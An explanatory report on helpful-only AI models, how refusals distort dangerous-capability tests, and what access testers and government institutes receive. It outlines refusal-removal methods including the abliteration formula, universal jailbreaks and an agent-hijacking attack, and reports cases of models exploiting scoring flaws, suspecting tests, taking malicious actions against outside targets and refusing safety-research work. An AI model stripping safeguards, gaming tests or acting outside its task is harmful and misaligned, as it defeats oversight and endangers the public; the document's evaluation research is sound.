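# Outside Testers' and Researchers' Access to Helpful-Only AI Models

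## What a helpful-only model is

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. AI companies make these versions mainly to find out what a model could help a criminal or terrorist do if its protections failed, and do not release them. The public version of the same model refuses many harmful requests and runs with filters and monitoring.

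A company's biosecurity team can ask the helpful-only version a question about growing a dangerous virus and grade the answer. A university researcher who asks the public version will often get a refusal, which is poor evidence of whether the model could have given a good answer. Companies have given some government bodies and contracted testers temporary access to helpful-only versions, but most independent researchers have never had access to one.

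### The layers of a deployed system

"Safeguards" is the general word for everything a developer does to prevent misuse. Some safeguards are inside the model and some are around it.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

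Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes post-training aimed at a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. In this method, people or other models judge answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Helpfulness training gets the model to do what the user asks, and harmlessness training gets it to refuse some requests.

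The remaining layers don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The first is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in tests, safety instructions in the system prompt on the company's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the programming interface (API) without those instructions.

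The next layer of safeguards consists of classifiers, separate models that screen prompts or answers and can block them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system in which a fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model reads those and blocks the high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer midway while a second check runs. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

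Account monitoring is the outermost layer. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review, and sometimes human review, and may then restrict, suspend or ban it. Vetted-access programmes also work at this layer, giving approved users a configuration with fewer restrictions than the public one.

### Four models that are easy to confuse

People use "unrestricted model" for at least four different things.

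| | Trained to follow requests | Refusals | Classifiers | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | Not trained in | None built in | The developer |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Left out or trained away | Usually off during capability tests | The developer |
| Normal model, classifiers off | Yes | Intact | Off | The developer |
| Safety-stripped open model | Yes | Suppressed afterwards | None, unless the user adds them | Anyone with the parameters |

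A base model lacks refusal training, but it also lacks everything else that post-training adds. OpenAI, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. A base model that scores badly on a weapons test may have failed to follow the question, so its score is weak evidence of what the finished product could do without its refusals.

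Switching off the classifiers around a model leaves its trained refusals in place, as the testing of GPT-6 Astra shows. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested an ordinary pre-release version and what OpenAI calls "bio-railfree (helpful-only)" versions, with the production classifiers off for the capability tests. The published scores on SecureBio's virology questions came from the ordinary version, and SecureBio had to leave out the questions that the model refused. A helpful-only version would, in principle, have refused none of them.

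A safety-stripped model starts as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone other than the developer then removes its refusals. One way is to train the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Another is abliteration, which edits the parameters directly to suppress the internal signal tied to refusal. The result can look much like a helpful-only model to a user, but whoever made it had only the finished model to work with, whereas the developer also has the training data and intermediate versions. It is also usually based on a different model from the one the researcher wanted to study, because the parameters of the leading closed models aren't public.

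### Why developers have to build one on purpose

A helpful-only model can be an earlier version of the assistant, from before refusal training began, but such a version doesn't always exist. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "pre-mitigation" for a model with no safeguards applied, which refuses nothing, and "post-mitigation" for the model after refusal training or filtering. The paper points out that a developer may train for several goals at once, including refusal. The developer then has no earlier pre-mitigation version to test and has to create a helpful-only model specially.

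OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) defines helpful-only models as those that "answer any request, even if the request is harmful". It describes developers creating them through post-training but doesn't specify a method.

Anthropic's descriptions vary more. In 2025, its researchers described models optimised for helpfulness but not harmlessness. The Opus 4.6 card describes models from which Anthropic "removed" safeguards and harmlessness training, and the Opus 5 card describes a version that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards". It is unclear from these descriptions whether Anthropic leaves out the safeguards and harmlessness training or removes them afterwards. Looser terms have caused worse problems. Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests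 as run "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests, and that Anthropic had reported on a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused.

A specially trained version can also differ from the product in ways unrelated to refusing. In one of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra, the model has to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. The product scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test about which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, with 0.45 to the product's 0.42. These gaps are small and may be mostly noise, but they are a reason not to treat either version's scores as an accurate measure of the other's abilities.

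Anthropic deals with this by testing many versions. For Opus 4.6, it ran its dangerous-capability tests on several helpful-only snapshots (copies saved at different points in training), several snapshots with full safety training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related science and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic counted all the scores, and many of the dangerous-capability results in the system card come from whichever version scored highest. So the published results for "the" helpful-only model may come from several models, and an outsider with access to only one snapshot has less evidence than Anthropic had.

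Helpful-only training can change a model's character as well as its abilities. The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7% on a measure of misaligned answers before any further training, apparently as a side effect of the helpful-only training.

### What developers use them for

Helpful-only models are mainly used to measure dangerous capabilities. A model's safeguards can fail if a user finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around them), undoes the refusals through a service that lets customers train the model further, or steals the parameters. Testing the helpful-only version gives an estimate of how dangerous the model could be if that happened. It is only an estimate because testers can't be sure they have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Testing the public version instead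 can be misleading. For instance, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over half the questions on a molecular biology test but did better than its rivals on the ones it answered.

Bowen and colleagues consider what results on a model's dangerous abilities and results on its refusals mean together. If a model has no dangerous abilities, weak refusals are mostly a warning about its successors. If it has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer it through a controlled interface but should not release its parameters. A harmless model and a dangerous one look the same from outside if both have strong refusals.

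Anthropic tested Opus 5 on automated influence campaigns. The final model refused the tasks, which didn't show whether it could do them. The helpful-only version attempted them, and Anthropic judged it well below the level needed to run such an operation on its own.

A second use is testing classifiers separately from refusals. If the model itself refuses nearly every harmful request, very few harmful answers reach the filter behind it, so a bad filter can look good. Putting a helpful-only model in front of the filter is one solution, but not the only one. OpenAI, for example, reports the performance of Astra's refusals and misuse monitors separately, and describes testing the monitors on a mixture of real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic conversations.

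Helpful-only models also produce training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters to recognise dangerous requests and answers. Such a filter needs many examples of both, and a model that refuses is a poor source of them. The team had a helpful-only model write queries across the permitted and forbidden categories, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

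The last use is research that a normal model might refuse to help with. A safety researcher may want a model to write examples of deception to train a detector, or to help train another model towards different values. A model with ordinary safety training can mistake this work for the harm it is meant to prevent. This happens often enough that Anthropic specifically examined Opus 4.6's refusals to assist with AI safety research.

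### Who the outsiders are, and the three views

Three groups outside the companies have an interest in these models. The first is government testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The second is external evaluators, which are organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer. They include SecureBio; METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete on their own; and Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception. The third is independent researchers, meaning academics, non-profits and private individuals with no testing agreement. They work with the public product or whatever they can download.

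One view is that access should stay narrow, and OpenAI's stated policy is a version of this. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models in the form meant for the public. It gives them deeper access, including to helpful-only models, when an evaluation needs it and under strict security. The reasoning is that safeguards exist to keep helpful-only models out of the wrong hands, and each new holder is another place a model could leak from. This view assumes that a small group of testers, whom the companies mostly choose, is enough to catch what the companies miss.

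Others hold that companies should have a duty to provide access, because a company that decides who may test its model, and on which version, also has a large say in what everyone else learns about it. Bowen and colleagues want the law to make companies disclose pre- and post-mitigation results to approved government bodies. Requiring companies to hand over the model itself, so that somebody else can produce the results, would go further, and supporters of that requirement have to say who would qualify for access and who would be responsible for a leak.

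The third view is that independent researchers should rely on open weights. They can download a capable model today, remove its refusals and publish what they find without signing a confidentiality agreement or having a company review the draft. How well this works depends on whether the modified open model is a good substitute for a closed developer's helpful-only model, and there are some practical reasons for doubt. When OpenAI wanted a worst-case estimate for its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, it trained the model adversarially and asked outsiders to review the method, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories had the infrastructure to repeat the work. Independent researchers would also have less need for a substitute if vetted-access programmes gave them a sufficiently unrestricted version of the closed models.

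## How refusals distort tests of what a model can do

OpenAI and Bowen and colleagues agree that counting refusals as failures makes a test understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside testers to report whether refusals affected their results and, if so, how many samples were compromised. The size of the error depends on how often the model refuses and on which tasks.

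### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks. The model completes 30, tries and fails at 20, and refuses 50. If refusals count as failures, it scores 30%. But it might have been able to complete anywhere from none to all of the tasks it refused, so its true ability is somewhere between 30% and 80%. The test can't narrow that range, which is 50 percentage points wide, the same as the refusal rate.

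Let *s* be the share of tasks the model completed, *r* the share it refused, and *q* the share of the refused tasks it would have completed if it had tried. Its true ability is *s* + *rq*, which could be anywhere from *s* to *s* + *r* because *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. A bigger test wouldn't narrow this range. With 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, sampling error would almost disappear, but *q* would be just as unknown.

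A common correction is to ignore the refused tasks and divide successes by attempts, which here gives 30 out of 50, or 60%. This is right only if *q* is also 60%, that is, if the refused tasks are on average as hard for the model as the others. The model's true ability is 40% if it could have done only 20% of the refused tasks, and 75% if it could have done 90% of them.

Models don't refuse at random, so there is little reason to expect *q* to be 60%. A model is more likely to refuse a request for help with a failing virus culture than a textbook question, and the request may also be harder, in which case 60% is too high. But a model will refuse a blunt request for a well-known poison, which is easy, and may answer a specialist's harder question about an obscure enzyme, in which case 60% is too low. Long tasks add another bias because they give the model more points at which to stop, so the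 tasks it finishes will tend to be shorter and easier.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off but the model's own refusals in place. On ABLE, a test in which the model works through biology tasks as an agent, the later version performed about as well as other leading models after a correction for refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports that a high refusal rate limited the analysis. GPT-5.5 could therefore have been much better than those models, or somewhat worse.

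A model version that refuses less lets testers measure *q* instead of assuming it. When CAISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, they mainly used the launch version and switched to a reduced-refusal version when the launch version refused. This approach is sensible if the two versions are about equally able.

Refusals also make models harder to compare. A second model that completes 50% of the tasks and refuses 5% has a true ability of 50–55%, which could be better or worse than the first model's 30–80%. Scoring each model only on the tasks it attempted doesn't settle the ranking, because the two models are then scored on different sets of tasks.

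Testers need to be able to recognise a refusal, and this has become harder. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), a paper on how models represent refusal internally, older models such as Llama 2 refused with stock phrases, so a program could detect a refusal by checking the first few words. Qwen 3 starts its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, and simple rules may not detect the refusal within the first thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Small models also often accept a request but then give useless information, and even human graders find these answers nearly impossible to classify.

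How answers are classified affects the upper end of the range. GPT-5.5 answered high-risk prompts with brief, high-level guidance instead of practical detail, and a grader could easily mark such an answer as a failed attempt. If 10 of the 20 failures in the example were answers of this kind, the model's true ability could be as high as 90%.

The refusal rate also varies with the set-up. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained the refusal policy, which the model then reasoned about before answering. Two testers could therefore get different scores from the same parameters if one used the website and the other used the API.

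*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports a model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attacks, the harmfulness of its answers and its refusal rate separately, without combining them into one score. The harmfulness rating covers only the requests the model answered. A model that refuses nearly every request can still get a high rating for the few it answers, so the rating means little without the refusal rate.

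### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results, because pre-mitigation results estimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, while post-mitigation results estimate what they could do with the model as sold. Both are lower bounds, since testers may miss some of the model's ability or a working jailbreak.

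To show how the two work together, Bowen and colleagues tested four models current in early 2025. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they instead used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). These questions test knowledge useful for making weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure post-mitigation behavior, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

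OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions on the knowledge test correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%. If the danger threshold is 60% on the knowledge test, o1 may be safe to offer through a controlled interface, but GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards first. Distinguishing o1 from the other models requires both tests, because its knowledge score was similar to GPT-4o's and its compliance rate was similar to Claude's and Gemini's.

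The example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the models. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, and at 80% all four models would pass the knowledge test. With only 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six answers. Multiple-choice questions also don't test practical skill, which a weapons test most needs to measure. Even so, outsiders can learn something about a closed model's dangerous knowledge without a helpful-only version if they ask questions it will answer.

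A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't do dangerous things even without safeguards, or because it reliably refuses to do them. The first argument requires a test in which the model wasn't refusing, so measuring ability on the public version alone isn't enough. One objection is that a company needs only one good argument, and that underlying ability matters less if the model reliably refuses. This is reasonable for a single release decision, but Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also guide planning, both for more capable models and for the failure of safeguards.

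Companies rarely published both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. For Gemini 1.5, Google gave only post-mitigation results, and said that refusals had increased without saying how often the model refused. Anthropic tested low-refusal versions and reported whether they crossed set thresholds, but gave no post-mitigation results. Meta summarised its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model. OpenAI set the best example in its report on o1, where it compared versions with and without safeguards in detail. Government bodies and outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models, possibly because they couldn't get access to other versions.

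Some of this has changed since March 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI was giving both CAISI and UK AISI a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5 alongside the launch version. Anthropic now sells some models in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the general version, with safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.1 in September 2026. Running the same test on both forms would give a comparison of results with and without those safeguards, although lifting safeguards in certain fields doesn't necessarily make a model helpful-only.

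The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a company's model report should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmark tests. It grades only the disclosure, so a report on a badly flawed test can comply if it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws.

Where scores are available both with and without refusals, removing refusals changes some a great deal and others hardly at all. The gaps between the released and helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's biology tests were small, as one would expect if the released version seldom refused those questions. The final version of Opus 5 refused Anthropic's influence-campaign tasks, so only the helpful-only version provided evidence of what the model could do.

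Bowen and colleagues compared Llama models before and after training them on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. The original 8-billion-parameter model refused 99% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the retrained model refused none. Accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions fell only from 54% to 52%. On the 39 open-ended requests, refusals fell from 80% to 8%, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 18% to 15%. Since the original model might have been able to answer some or all of the requests it refused, its true ability could have been anywhere from 18% to 98%. These results suggest it was near the bottom of that range. Bowen and colleagues don't put much trust in the open-ended scores, because the automatic grader was inconsistent. For one model, it counted more correct answers than there were answers. Still, the results give reason not to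 assume that a model could have correctly answered every request it refused.

### The safety gap in open models

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind that paper, followed it with a larger study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much more dangerous open-weight models become when their safeguards are removed. The study covered Meta's Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

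The researchers removed refusals in two ways, by further training on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by abliteration, which the study calls refusal ablation. For abliteration, they recorded the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The differences between these averages gave candidate directions associated with refusing. They chose the direction, *v*, whose removal produced the fewest refusals while leaving the model's output on harmless prompts largely unchanged. They then replaced each weight matrix *W* with *W* − (*vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²)*W*, which removes any component along *v* from the matrix's output.

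The study's main measure, "effective dangerous capabilities", is the product of two scores. The first is accuracy on WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To keep refusals out of this score, the researchers used whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, even if a refusal was more likely. The second is how often the model complied with 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests written by another model. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after stripping.

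The table gives the biology results for Llama models before and after training on the 51 harmful examples. The last two columns are calculated from the study's rounded scores.

| Model size | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
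| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama-3.3) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Tests of only the original models would have shown almost no increase in danger from the smallest to the largest, because the largest refused just as reliably. But knowledge scores rose from 57% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and a small amount of training made that knowledge usable. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell from public documents, Meta and Alibaba ran their own safety tests only with the refusals in place.

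On the 8-billion-parameter model, abliteration worked better than training on harmful examples. It raised compliance to 98% and barely changed the quality of the model's answers to harmless trivia questions, which scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the original. Training on harmful examples lowered that score to 0.70. The researchers couldn't abliterate the 405-billion-parameter model on their hardware, but training did less damage to its answers, lowering their score from 0.97 to 0.92.

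Training can also weaken safeguards by accident. After the researchers trained the models on 50 ordinary examples with safe responses, some of which were refusals, compliance with the dangerous biology requests rose from 3% to 64% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3% to 60% in the 405-billion-parameter one.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between original and abliterated models widens with scale. That holds between the smallest and largest models, but the Llama gap dips at 70 billion parameters because the original Llama-3.3 complied with 18% of requests. The older Llama-3.1 model of the same size complied with 39%, and its gap was only 0.34. In the Qwen family, the gap was 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.41 at 7 billion and 0.65 at both 32 and 72 billion. Much of that growth came from the larger original models refusing more. Before abliteration, the 1.5-billion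 model complied with 75% of the biology requests and the 32-billion model with 20%. A wide gap can therefore mean that the abliterated model is dangerous, that the original had good refusals, or both. The abliterated model's own score is a better guide to worst-case risk, and it rose with size in both families.

Multiplying the two scores has a similar weakness to dividing by attempts. It assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous open-ended requests as it is at mild multiple-choice questions. The researchers acknowledge that their figure is too high if the model is worse at the dangerous requests, and the poor open-ended scores in the earlier FAR.AI paper suggest that it may well be worse. The study also covers only two model families, both from 2024, with fairly simple safeguards. It is strong evidence that refusals were hiding knowledge in these models, but weaker evidence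 about how much practical help the stripped versions could give.

### What removing refusals leaves unsolved

A helpful-only model still needs good elicitation, because a weak set-up can hide ability just as refusals do. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model scored 22% on the WMDP chemistry questions in one FAR.AI paper and 40% in the other, which used a different scoring set-up; guessing would score about 25%. The token limit also matters for tasks that take many steps. OpenAI cites UK AISI tests on simulated computer networks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the tests would not have shown the full ability of even a model that never refused.

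Existing helpful-only models don't always comply fully either, as *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found, so testers still have to count refusals.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot than a refusal because the model appears to be trying. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that a high score might cause its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and removing its refusals wouldn't fix that.

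Unlike refusals, cheating raises a model's score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. UK AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand to catch cheating, and says that to the best of its knowledge none has gone undetected. If a test has many refusals and some undetected cheating, the two errors could partly cancel out and produce a plausible score.

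A helpful-only score also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, since it would be the same whether they were excellent or useless. To measure that, testers have to attack the protected system. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a single jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

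## What government testing institutes have been given

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards well before GPT-5.5, sometimes with far more access than an ordinary attacker has. In the best-documented case, it began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the main account of this work, lists helpful-only models among the things UK AISI received.

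### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's team combined biosecurity experts with specialists in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a system to answer many different forbidden questions. OpenAI gave them five kinds of access:

- prototypes of safeguards that weren't yet public
- helpful-only versions of its models, "with certain guardrails removed"
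- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors
- the option of having particular safeguards and penalties switched off, so that the team could test one part of the system at a time.

The word "certain" leaves some doubt about how unrestricted the helpful-only versions were. *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, a CyberScoop news report on the same work, describes them as stripped of any guardrails, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. It also says the companies shared training data, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions.

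UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings.

UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed some engineering faults, corrected some of its policy enforcement, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also kept a set of the universal jailbreaks and used them to measure whether its monitors were improving. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed these faults.

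According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the full system became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak that got past every layer required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. On this account, OpenAI's monitoring would probably detect a malicious user developing such an attack, and OpenAI would eventually ban them.

That last step is a prediction, because OpenAI had turned off its account-banning system so that UK AISI could work efficiently. The tests therefore couldn't show how soon a real attacker would lose access. OpenAI also gives no success rates from the start and end of the work, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how large the improvement was. AISI's own account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is very short. It confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic provided "in-depth model access", including non-public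 tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the rest.

### Why an institute wants both versions

Like a company, a government needs the helpful-only version to see what help a model could give a user, and the safeguarded version to see how hard that help is to get. For example, the helpful-only version might be able to guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. That is an urgent problem if anyone can get the same help from the public product in an afternoon, but less urgent if it takes a team of specialists several months.

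The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. This time is a rough measure of how strong the safeguards were and doesn't show how much the tips would help a criminal.

Testers can also use the helpful-only version to judge how well a jailbreak works. A jailbroken model may give a vague or wrong answer, perhaps because the attack has impaired it. If the helpful-only version answers the same question well, the jailbreak has extracted only part of what the model can provide. If both answers are poor, the model may not be capable of a much better one. Anthropic says that helpful-only versions allowed government testers to score harmful outputs precisely. It doesn't describe the scoring, but this kind of comparison may have been part of it.

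Testers can find weaknesses faster when individual safeguards are switched off. If a system has three layers and each independently stops nine out of ten attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. A tester who can attack only the finished product might try hundreds of times and learn almost nothing. With two of the layers switched off, about one attempt in ten gets past the third, and the tester can study each success. Real layers aren't fully independent, and an attack that beats one may also beat the next, so the tester still has to try the whole system afterwards.

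OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding without the same privileged access and expertise. A jailbreak discovered this way proves that a weakness exists, but doesn't show how likely an ordinary attacker is to find it. To estimate that, testers also need to work with only what an ordinary attacker has.

### What other tests and agreements document

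Companies and institutes often describe access as "early" or "in-depth", but neither term means that the model was helpful-only. The table lists the least restricted access that public accounts clearly describe.

| Developer and model | Institute | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o1 (2024) | Both | Early access |
| OpenAI: biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | UK AISI | Helpful-only versions, with some safeguards off |
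| OpenAI: security of ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI | Early access, then the public product |
| Anthropic: models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Both | Helpful-only and unprotected versions |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | UK AISI | Version not stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 (2026) | Both | Reduced-refusal version |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | UK AISI | Cybersecurity classifiers off |
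| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | Raw chain of thought |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI: agreements (2026) | CAISI | Early access; no company linked to a helpful-only version |

An institute with early access may be testing a model that still refuses requests and is also less capable than the finished product. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test by UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) during a limited period before release. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes adapted their set-up to compensate. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

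CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 concerned a different danger, that an attacker could take over someone else's agent. Early access helped CAISI understand the system's design before it attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, the attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

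OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version in this case, and CAISI may not have needed one, since the agent's willingness to answer dangerous questions wasn't the main issue. OpenAI says CAISI had also been testing its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology for more than a year, but doesn't say which versions CAISI used.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers models ranging from "completely unprotected versions" to ones with full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. It also gave them helpful-only versions for measuring capabilities, early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, and detailed lists of prohibited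 requests.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. An attacker whose message is blocked normally learns only that the attempt failed, whereas a score shows whether it came close. With this help, the institutes found several kinds of weakness before and after release. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system in response to one universal jailbreak, because a simple patch would have left the underlying problem in place. Anthropic says it gave this access to both governments' testers but does not say whether each institute received everything on the list.

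Less is known about what CAISI receives under its newer agreements. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards body to which CAISI belongs, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, along with other research. NIST said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it didn't say which developers do so or how often they remove the safeguards completely. This is good evidence that CAISI routinely receives such models, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI has supplied one.

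UK AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, but AISI's brief summaries of the agreements don't specify model versions.

### Testing with the classifiers off

UK AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests are harder to interpret because UK AISI doesn't always specify in its reports which safeguards were switched off. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten attempts and averaged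 22 steps.

UK AISI doesn't say whether it tested the model with its safeguards on, with the classifiers off, or in a helpful-only version, so readers can't tell whether a refusal or a filter ended any of the seven incomplete attempts. The successes are still informative, because safeguards can't have stopped the model in those runs.

GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. UK AISI also had the reduced-refusal version, so it could check how much refusals affected this result.

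UK AISI later said that it had deliberately disabled the developers' cybersecurity classifiers in one of its tests, when it disclosed that agents in that test had acted on the live internet. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that this was "standard in our cyber testing". AISI identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models it tested this way. If the practice was already standard in April, it would have applied to Mythos Preview too, but UK AISI's report on that model doesn't confirm this.

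Turning off a model's classifiers doesn't remove its trained refusals, so these tests show only that UK AISI receives filter-free access. The accounts that mention helpful-only or reduced-refusal versions show that it has sometimes received those too.

For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI added tests of how the model behaves when a task is hard and forbidden shortcuts are available. Other models simulated all the results of Astra's actions, so Astra had no contact with real networks. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

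A helpful-only version isn't necessarily the right one for a test of this kind, because the test is meant to show what the released model would choose to do, and training a model to comply with every request could change its choices. UK AISI needed to see Astra's reasoning, which sometimes showed that the model recognised the environment was simulated. UK AISI was still investigating how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

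### Uneven access to a model's reasoning

Access to chains of thought has varied between companies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research if a company used them as research assistants. They had the full chain of thought from three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) but not from OpenAI's GPT-5.

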